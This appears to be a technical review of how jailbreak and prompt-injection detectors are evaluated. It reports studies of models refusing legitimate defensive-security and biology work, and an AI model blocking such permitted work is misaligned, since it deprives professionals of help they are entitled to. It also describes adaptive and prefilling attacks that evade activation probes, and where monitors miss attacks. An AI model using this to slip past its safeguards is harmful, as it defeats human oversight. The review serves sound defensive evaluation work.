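Smaller calibration sets make the threshold less reliable. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) calibrated its threshold on 100 clean inputs, so a 1% false-alarm target put the threshold at the single largest score. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by resampling the calibration data, but a resample cannot contain a score above the original maximum, so the error bars can't show how much higher the threshold might have been with other inputs.

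Some evaluators use round-number thresholds instead of calibrated ones. Fomin reported that a classifier flagged 6.8% of benign prompts and 71.2% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5, and 3.7% of benign prompts and 59.5% of jailbreaks at 0.9. Even the higher threshold would produce about 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges, so these results don't show how many jailbreaks the classifier would catch at a false-alarm rate that a large service could accept.

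### How many benign prompts a claim needs

After fixing the threshold, the evaluator measures the false-positive rate on fresh benign prompts. If none of them raises an alarm, the true rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

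The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting a series of operations without a serious complication, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) used the exact version to plan how many patients a study needs. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs 5,990 benign prompts without an alarm by the exact version, or 6,000 by the rule of three.

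Any alarm raises the number required. The table gives approximate sample sizes for the same 95% upper limit.

| False alarms observed | Prompts needed to show a rate below 1% | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 21,000 |

An evaluator should plan for some false alarms. Even a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the claimed rate, has a 45% chance of raising at least one in 6,000 prompts. The evaluator should choose the sample size in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good enough makes the upper limit on the rate too low.

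A sample of 5,000 conversations is large enough to give a useful estimate of a false alarm rate near 0.4%, but too small for a rate near 0.05%. In Anthropic's earlier test of *Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Treating these as a simple count gives a 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.59%. Two refusals in 5,000 would be compatible with any rate from 0.005% to 0.14%.

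These calculations assume the prompts are independent. Six thousand prompts written by 50 people provide less evidence than 6,000 from different people, since one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Testing the threshold also requires different prompts from the ones used to set it. If the threshold is the highest of 6,000 benign scores, none of those prompts can score above it, however poor the detector is.

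### Thresholds that fail on real users

A large sample doesn't help if it differs from the traffic the detector will process. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that reads activations to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. Its thresholds were chosen to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs, but on the test set, the version built on a Gemma model flagged 6% of benign text. Most of its false alarms came from two sources of benign inputs.

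*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem across four internal-state detectors. One was a linear probe. Another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect checks for activations related to refusal. The researchers tested the detectors on four fairly old, small models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

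The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate, once using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and once using about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. They then measured false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

The Dolly threshold worked on other Dolly prompts, where MTK's false-positive rate on Llama 2 stayed close to 5%. But on ToxicChat, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model. The linear probe also flagged too many benign ToxicChat prompts, and correcting its threshold greatly reduced its average recall across the twelve attack families.

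| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

In the Dolly results, the probe on Llama 2 caught 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms. On traffic from real users, it could catch 95% of attacks or keep false alarms to 5%, but not both.

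Chance explains little of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance might raise the measured rate to about 9%, and most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. The Dolly threshold was too low for other benign traffic partly because MTK and the probe had other Dolly prompts in their benign reference data, which gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores.

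On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly produced false alarm rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations, counting a text filter included for comparison. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on the other, though not perfectly. WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some of the apparent false alarms there may be correct detections. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

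### High AUROC with low recall

Calibrating on real user traffic brought the false-positive rates close to 5% but exposed attack families that the detectors mostly missed. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, a family of attacks that add an optimised suffix to a fixed template, but its recall was only 11.4%. On Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the recall was 0.2%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose every attack prompt gets the same score, and 5.8% of benign prompts score higher. A random attack prompt then scores higher than a random benign one 94.2% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.942. But a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts is above the attacks' score, so it catches none of them. Lowering the threshold to flag the top 6% catches them all. MTK's scores on Llama 2 came close to this, with recall on SAA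 rising from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so the researchers built a set of 850 different requests with the same template and suffixes. MTK still detected only 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the suffix, it detected more than 93% on both models.

A 5% limit on false alarms still allows up to 50,000 in a million harmless exchanges, so Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a 1% limit. At 1%, no internal-state detector averaged more than 41.6% recall. The table gives the averages for MTK and the linear probe, with thresholds set on data from real users.

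| Model | Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | MTK | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |
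| Vicuna | Linear probe | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Anyone choosing a detector for Llama 3 by AUROC would pick MTK, although the probe caught more than twice as many attacks at the 1% limit. The text filter flags prompts whose wording has a low probability under a language model. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.574, not much better than guessing, but it caught 17.1% of attacks at the 1% limit, more than MTK, because it detected almost all attacks from a few families with odd-looking suffixes. A filter that performs poorly on average can therefore still be a useful addition to a probe.

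These comparisons are less exact than they look in the table. The probe on Llama 3 flagged 2 of the 500 benign test prompts, and MTK on Vicuna flagged 10. The 95% intervals for the true false-positive rates are roughly 0.05% to 1.4% for the probe and 1.0% to 3.7% for MTK, so the two detectors may have been running at quite different operating points.

Every attack in *Beyond AUROC* was static, so these recall figures are probably higher than the detectors would achieve against an adaptive attacker. They also don't measure joint success. The false-alarm results are more general, because harmless users' prompts don't depend on the attacker's skill.

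### Reference data and random seeds

A detector's recall can also depend on which reference prompts its designers happened to use. At each layer, MTK finds the $k$ benign reference prompts nearest to the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones are nearer still. If $m_j$ malicious prompts are nearer than the $j$-th benign one, MTK computes

$$r=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j$$

For example, with $k=3$ and counts of 0, 1 and 4, $r$ is about 3.7. An anomaly detector then examines how $r$ changes from layer to layer. Replacing some of the reference prompts changes the counts, which changes a prompt's score even though the prompt itself is the same.

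MTK's designers had fixed one random seed for each model. The seed determines the reference prompts, the attack sample and the anomaly detector. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds. AUROC averaged over all attacks changed little, but recall on individual attack families often changed a lot. On Mistral, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when the researchers redrew only the reference prompts. In every run, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had a recall below 20%.

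The published seeds ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Seeds chosen without regard to the results would very rarely rank this high on all four, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how the designers picked the published ones. However they were picked, their ranking is a reason to report the spread over many seeds.

To test whether the reference prompts caused the changes in recall, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA recall at 0.2%, so the improvement came from the SAA-style prompts. On Mistral, adding the SAA-style prompts lowered SAA recall from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the other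 families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A provider that adds examples of the latest jailbreak to its reference data may therefore weaken the detector against older jailbreaks. The provider then needs to recalibrate the threshold, as the researchers did after each replacement, and retest the detector against every attack family.

### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

Random user traffic contains few hard negatives, which are benign inputs that closely resemble harmful ones. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The software's owner and someone preparing a break-in could send the same request, word for word.

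Detectors often flag many harmless inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three text classifiers on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. The classifiers flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of them. A language model that Fomin instructed to act as a security analyst caught 93% of one kind of prompt injection, but it also flagged 40.6% of the prompts in OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions, and 91.1% of a set of benign emails. Its overall false-positive rate was 18.9%, well below its rate on either of these sources.

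Suppose security staff send 0.5% of a service's harmless requests, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their requests but only 0.03% of everyone else's. In a million harmless requests, it raises about 500 false alarms on security staff and 300 on all other users. The overall rate of 0.08% looks excellent, even though the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the security staff's requests. A test set with equal numbers of requests from both groups would give a rate of 5%, about 60 times the rate on the service's actual traffic.

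An evaluator should therefore report the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic separately from the rate on hard negatives. The provider can use the first to estimate how many false alarms to expect, while the second shows whether the detector responds to harm or only to the subject. Readers can calculate the overall rate by weighting each rate by that kind of traffic's real share.

### Who bears the false alarms

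People whose work involves dangerous subjects receive a large share of the false alarms. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that student teams sent to language models while defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, but zero for reading logs.

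Requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Requests explaining that the work was authorised were also refused more often, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for those without an explanation. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the explanation, the rate fell to 13.7%.

The refusals came from the models themselves, which date from 2024, and the count includes vague or deflecting answers. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about internal-state detectors. Still, a probe trained on attackers' requests could easily learn to react to vocabulary that defenders also use. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid the problem by using models without safeguards, an option that defenders in ordinary organisations often don't have.

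Biologists and chemists have had similar trouble. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it expected many false positives but thought misuse could cause catastrophic harm. A retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in August. The model still diverts questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

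Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's intended scope. Toxicology is inside that scope, so diverting a toxicologist's legitimate question does not count. A provider can therefore report a very low false positive rate while entire professions cannot use the product. Readers need to know what the provider counts as benign and, ideally, how often the system blocks legitimate work within the classifier's scope.

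False alarms can also drive customers away. The head of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

One remedy is to use different safeguards for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer restrictions, though Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block allowed work. Each level is a separate operating point and needs its own measurements of recall and false alarms. The threat model should also include an attacker who steals or misuses a verified account.

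### Measuring again after a change

A successful attack often leads the provider to lower the threshold or retrain the detector. For MTK on Llama 2, a slightly lower threshold would have raised recall on SAA from 11.4% to 100%. It would also have raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 22,000 more false alarms per million harmless exchanges. The provider therefore has to report the new false-positive rate along with the new recall.

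Retraining can have the same effect even if the threshold stays the same, because the new detector gives different scores to the same prompts. Users may notice before the provider does. After Anthropic updated a classifier for Claude Opus 4.7, users complained of a surge in blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Complaints are a good reason to measure the false alarm rate, but they can't establish it, since nobody knows how many users had no trouble.

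The provider should measure the false alarm rate on benign prompts that it did not use to adjust the detector. If it keeps changing the detector until the alarms on one test set disappear, that set has become training data, and the rate measured on it will be too low. The evaluator should then run a new adaptive attack at the same threshold, because a change that reduces false alarms may also give attackers a new way to evade the detector.

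## Where published probe evaluations fall short

Four studies published between November 2025 and June 2026 attacked internal-state detectors or tested them on unfamiliar traffic. They give enough detail for readers to check many results, and some headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### JBShield and a success rate of zero

JBShield, presented at a major security conference in 2025, checks a model's activations for both a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept, each at a single layer. Its designers tried an adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B and reported a 0% success rate. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar point out that the designers did not describe this attack in detail and that no code for it was public, so outsiders could not check how strong it was.

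Derya and Sunar built their own attacks, giving the attacker the weights of both the model and the detector and up to 600 search steps per request. They counted a joint success only when an automated grader judged the answer unsafe and JBShield missed the prompt. However, their success rates leave out searches that never produced a usable prompt. The table includes those searches in the denominator for the best version of three kinds of attack, each tried on 100 harmful requests.

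| Aim of the attack | Searches that produced a prompt | Joint successes | Published rate | Rate over all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get an answer | 98 | 6 | 6.1% | 6% |
| Evade the detector | 94 | 47 | 50.0% | 47% |
| Do both | 88 | 47 | 53.4% | 47% |

Over all 100 requests, the best attack that combined the two aims only ties with the best attack that concentrated on evasion, although its published rate is higher. Derya and Sunar also report an average of 46.2% across five settings of the combined attack, which falls to 42.8% (214 of 500) when every request is counted.

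JBShield still performs poorly after these corrections, since 47% is far from zero. Against the recalibrated versions of the detector, the attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of 100 requests. The most successful attack run among these had a published rate of 64.1%, higher than the 53.4% in the abstract. JBShield's second component adjusts the model's activations when it detects either concept. With that component on, the combined attack in the table still succeeded on 27 requests.

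JBShield's good results on static attacks depend on the generous assumption that the provider knows in advance which family of jailbreak an attacker is using. It detected between 77% and 100% of the prompts from nine standard families, but it needs 30 examples of each family and uses different settings for each.

### RTV and a success rate of 7%

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely the activations align with this direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to two reference groups, one of 100 harmless prompts and one of 100 plainly harmful prompts. RTV flags any prompt that is far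 from both groups.

RTV passes a plainly harmful request because it is close to the second reference group, and relies on the model to refuse it. The false-positive rate therefore counts flags on both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag 5% of the two reference groups combined. On new prompts, RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless ones and 3 of 100 plainly harmful ones. Only the 7% measures false alarms on harmless traffic, and with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

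RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the combined attack on JBShield, and 133 of them (81%) when the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. These results are weak evidence about other attacks, because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how this attack had changed the model's activations.

They also attacked RTV themselves, giving the attacker the detector's reference data and threshold, and tried two new attacks on 100 requests each. One succeeded on four requests and the other on seven. The exact 95% interval for the more successful attack's success rate is 2.9% to 13.9%. If the two attacks used the same requests but never succeeded on the same one, an attacker who could choose between them for each request would have succeeded on 11.

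The attacks got the model to comply about 95% of the time but rarely evaded RTV. Every prompt that evaded RTV also got the model to comply, so the better attack's evasion rate was the same as its rate of doing both, about 7%.

Several static attacks, which were not adapted to RTV, evaded it more often. RTV missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request. It also missed 28% of AutoDAN's prompts and 12% of standard GCG's. These figures measure only evasion, because the comparison counted flags and did not check for harmful answers. Each attack family had only 50 prompts, so RTV missed 21 of PAIR's. If the model gave harmful help on just four of those, PAIR's joint success rate would be 8%, higher than that of the attack built for RTV. An adaptive attack that a static one might beat is probably too weak to show how robust a detector is.

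The way Derya and Sunar tuned their attacks also suggests that stronger ones may have been possible. A weight in each attack sets the balance between evading RTV and getting an answer. They tried five values from 0.1 to 5 on 20 requests and kept 0.1, the smallest, so an even smaller value might have worked better. Most searches used all 600 of their allotted steps, and the average search used 514.5. RTV can accept a prompt because it resembles either reference group, but both attacks tried only one of these routes. Derya and Sunar tested only one family of attacks, on one model.

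Derya and Sunar report that attacking RTV took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times the 39.6 needed to attack JBShield. The JBShield average seems to leave out the 12 searches that never produced a prompt. If those ran for the full 600 steps, they alone would bring the average over 100 requests to 72, which is already more than 39.6. Including them on that assumption gives about 107 steps per request, so RTV raised the attacker's average effort only about fivefold. Steps per successful attack rose more, from about 227 to 7,350, or about 32-fold.

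*Revisiting JBShield* acknowledges that RTV was tested on only one model and never against embedding attacks, and that it did poorly on PAIR. Derya and Sunar still argue that RTV resists attack because the changes that make a model comply also tend to make the 15 numbers RTV uses look abnormal. They think a better search could not remove this conflict for most requests. This would be an important advantage, but two attacks from one family are not enough to establish it, especially since Bailey and colleagues evaded Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations when they could control the embeddings.

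### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a different question: whether a probe still works when real traffic differs from its training data. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then measured errors on nine test sets that each differed from the training data in some way. They trained each design 100 times from different random starts and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

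Kramár and colleagues compared designs by combining the nine error rates into one weighted score. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The heavy weight on ordinary traffic is reasonable, since misuse is rare. In an earlier round, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The table shows the errors of the design they selected under both sets of weights, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when they instructed it to classify the prompts.

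| Test set | Error measured | Selected probe | Same design, earlier weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary traffic | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary traffic | False alarms | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | False alarms | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| Multi-message hard negatives | False alarms | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
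| Long attacks | Misses | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
| Multi-message attacks | Misses | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% |
| "Adaptive red teaming" | Misses | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, even though it missed 42.46% of one set of attacks. The error can be this low because one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is weighted as heavily as ten points of misses on the red-teaming set. Under the earlier weights, the same design had a weighted error of 0.88%, although it missed 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts. Kramár and colleagues explain that they changed the weights once because the miss rates were so high, and they publish both sets of results.

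Readers can't easily recalculate the score. Applying the stated weights to the nine rates gives about 4.2%, so the published 2.64% must depend on some detail missing from the formula. The individual error rates are much more informative, but some are based on very few prompts. All the published rates for multi-message hard negatives are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this set contains only 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.48% would then be 7 false alarms, and the true rate could be roughly 5% to 22%.

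To build the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro embedded each harmful request from the short test set in a narrative prompt. An automated grader then compared the answer to each narrative prompt with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This check guards against rewrites that evade the probe only because they are no longer harmful. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 prompts in the test set.

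Kramár and colleagues first built a more adaptive attacker. It had up to ten turns per request, and after each turn it received feedback on whether its prompt had passed the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer. In a trial with 100 requests, each run 20 times, this feedback worked no better than repeating the first attempt, so they dropped it. For the final set, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each prompt in a single attempt, without feedback from any probe.

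The monitor still influenced the set of prompts indirectly. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step, tuned the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro so that more of the resulting prompts would both pass the monitor and get harmful answers. The share that did both rose from 20% to 26%. This tuning makes the attack adaptive by Aremu and colleagues' definition, though only weakly. The study then tested all 16 classifiers on the same finished prompts, so most of them faced prompts tuned against a different monitor. An attacker who could adjust each prompt to the selected probe would probably evade it more than 42% of the time.

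The attacker, more than the probes, may explain why feedback did not help. When Blandfort and Graham used GPT-5 against a different probe, it improved greatly with feedback. GPT-5 had an easier task, since it did not have to get a harmful answer from a model, but the contrast is a reason to repeat the Gemini experiment with a stronger attacker.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they consider the whole field far from adversarial robustness in this domain. The language models they tested as classifiers also struggled, with Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 33.87% of the red-teaming prompts. The study is good evidence that probes can handle long prompts and unfamiliar traffic with little compute, but the researchers do not claim that its 2.64% figure measures robustness.

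### Zero successes in 40 attempts

The June 2026 version of *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, by Subhadip Mitra, reported an even stronger result against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that the model continues as though it had already agreed to help. Mitra's response-time probe reads the activations while the model generates its next five tokens and stops the answer if the probe's score is above 0.5. The paper reported that all 40 attacks on each of the seven models failed.

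In a November 2026 notice on the revised version, Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code had left the first version's empirical results, including this one, unsupported. The notice also covers the study's adaptive tests, including the 65% detection rate on Llama when the attacker searched for low-scoring variants, and the case in which the Llama probe stopped every benign input. The errors do not affect the theoretical argument that a defence cannot detect some attacks if it decides whether to act by checking one layer's activations against a benign reference, because an attacker can aim for activations that lie inside the reference.

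Even with correct code, 40 attempts with no successes would have supported only a modest claim. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be $1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 7.2\%$ (the exact calculation behind the rule of three), about the rate that Derya and Sunar achieved against RTV. This limit applies only to attempts like those tested, which used a small set of familiar openings. An attacker who wrote new openings could do better.

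Some of the 40 attempts would have failed even without the probe. On Gemma 2 9B, the first version gave a success rate of 28% (11 of 40) with no defence, so the probe had only 11 chances to prevent a success. Stopping all 11 would show, with the same confidence, only that it lets through fewer than about 24% of the attacks that would otherwise work.

Mitra published the code, the attacks and the result for every prompt, so other researchers can check and repeat the work. Many studies of detectors release less, so an error of this kind in one of them could go unnoticed for years.

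### Finding failures by prompting a language model

Blandfort and Graham showed that an evaluator can learn a lot about a probe without gradients or access to its weights. Their probe flags high-stakes conversations, and it had an AUROC of 0.91 on datasets it wasn't trained on. They asked language models to write conversations that the probe would miss and ordinary conversations that it would wrongly flag. GPT-5 caused false alarms in 20.0% of its first attempts and in 88.0% of its attempts in the second half of the run. Most evaluations don't search for false alarms this way, and the result suggests that a probe with a low false-alarm rate on random traffic can still flag some kinds of harmless conversation almost every time.

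The attacking models also summarised what had worked. The probe tended to miss serious matters described in bland, procedural language, such as a note to hospital staff about pausing the programming of patients' pain-relief pumps. It wrongly flagged a class exercise about a financial crisis, even though the prompt said the exercise was fictional. A developer can use such patterns to write new training examples, which would be much harder with only a success rate.

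In a second test, on a probe for Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 had to keep its conversations within one of five settings, such as medicine or finance. It still caused misses in 69.4% of attempts and false alarms in 27.9%. One false alarm came from a question about buying a 99-cent set of digital paintbrushes with threatening-sounding licence terms. Results varied greatly between settings. For conversations about misaligned AI assistants, GPT-5 caused misses 89% of the time but false alarms only 3% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run, and Blandfort and Graham warn that repeated runs can differ substantially. A second table gives an average miss rate of 76.2% for what appears to be the same test.

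These failure rates are not comparable with attack success rates. In most jailbreak tests, the evaluator chooses the requests, and the attacker has to get an answer to each one. Here GPT-5 could write about anything high-stakes, so after finding one weakness it could produce many variations on it, and a high failure rate might reflect dozens of weaknesses or only a few. The test also measures only misclassification, not joint success, because GPT-5 did not have to obtain harmful help from a model.

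The labels are uncertain too, because another version of GPT-5 decided which conversations were high-stakes. It gave that label to a conversation in which a user was having trouble updating the mailing address for an investment account. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with the label, but the experiment would have counted a miss if the probe had called the conversation ordinary. They also used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of calibrating one on ordinary traffic. The probe might miss more high-stakes conversations at a threshold that kept false alarms rare enough for a large service.

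### What probes learn from their training data

The paintbrush example suggests that the Qwen3 8B probe had partly learned to recognise legal language instead of high stakes. Such shortcuts are common. Fomin's probes could use a prompt's source dataset as a clue to its label, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes trained to recognise malicious prompts relied on superficial patterns, namely the format of instructions and vocabulary common in malicious requests. When the researchers controlled for these patterns, the probes were poor at distinguishing malicious from benign text.

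A detector can score well on a test by relying on a shortcut. Suppose 90% of the harmful prompts in a dataset are direct commands, compared with 10% of the benign ones. A detector that flags all commands and nothing else would have a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90 on new prompts from the same source, even though its output would depend only on how a prompt was phrased. It would flag every benign command, and an attacker could evade it completely by phrasing every request as a question.

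Prompt length can also mislead a detector. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a request was surrounded by computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones. Another design, which used the highest-scoring tokens, caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a high-scoring token. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of raising a false alarm.

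The selected design averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It did well on both long attacks and long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The researchers could fix the weakness on long prompts because they had a separate test set for each kind of traffic. A single test set with a typical mix of lengths might never have revealed it.

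To check for other shortcuts, an evaluator can write pairs of prompts with the same format, subject and length, only one of which asks for something harmful. A detector that has learned to recognise harm should score the two differently, while one that relies on shortcuts will give them similar scores. An attacker can lower such a detector's score by changing the style of a request without changing what it asks for.

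### Faults that recur

Each of these faults can appear in otherwise careful work, and they don't all favour the same side.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out searches that failed | The JBShield re-test gives 47 successes as a share of 88 instead of 100 | The attack looks stronger |
| Stopping the tuning too soon | The best weight against RTV was the smallest one tried | The defence looks stronger |
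| Combining different errors in one score | A Gemini probe with a weighted error of 2.64% missed 42.46% of one set of attacks | Missed attacks are easy to overlook |
| Calling an attack adaptive when it gets little feedback | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each red-teaming prompt without seeing the probe's reaction | The defence looks stronger |
| Drawing strong conclusions from few attempts | Zero successes in 40 is compatible with a success rate of 7% | The defence looks stronger |
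| Letting the attacker choose the subject | GPT-5 could repeat any weakness it found in the high-stakes probe | The attack looks stronger |
| Testing on data that resembles the training data | A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones | The defence looks stronger |

Faults that make an attack look stronger are usually easier to correct than faults that make it look weaker. A reader can correct the success rate by dividing 47 by 100, and a second reader can discard false successes by checking the attack prompts. If an attack was too weak, someone has to build a better one to find out how much the original result overstated the defence.

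### How defenders respond

Probe developers have reasonable answers to some of this criticism, including that probes cost far less to run than language-model classifiers. According to Kramár and colleagues, checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running a service. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on the weighted score, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. If a provider can't afford to run a large classifier on all its traffic, its realistic alternative to an imperfect probe may be a weaker classifier or none at all. But low cost doesn't make a robustness claim more accurate, and the provider still needs to know how often the probe fails.

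An evaluation can also be defended on the grounds that it should be judged by its purpose. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini study set out to handle long prompts and unfamiliar traffic, and a probe that catches careless or unskilled misuse can be worth deploying even if an expert can evade it. This defence works for their study because they say that adaptive attacks remain unsolved. It doesn't work for the JBShield paper, which reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 0% of the time.

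The most important reply is that providers rarely use a probe alone. Derya and Sunar suggest combining detectors like RTV with an analysis of the prompt's meaning, since PAIR's fluent prompts can produce activations that look harmless. Kramár and colleagues recommend a cascade that accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also prefer fixed thresholds to random ones, because an attacker facing a random rule could resubmit the same prompt until it passed.

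A cascade makes evasion harder because the attacker has to push the probe's score below the lower threshold to avoid the language model. But the language model, however good, never checks a prompt that scores below that threshold. The published cascade results are weighted errors on fixed test sets, and they do not measure how often an attacker targeting the whole system could get a prompt below the threshold and still get harmful help.
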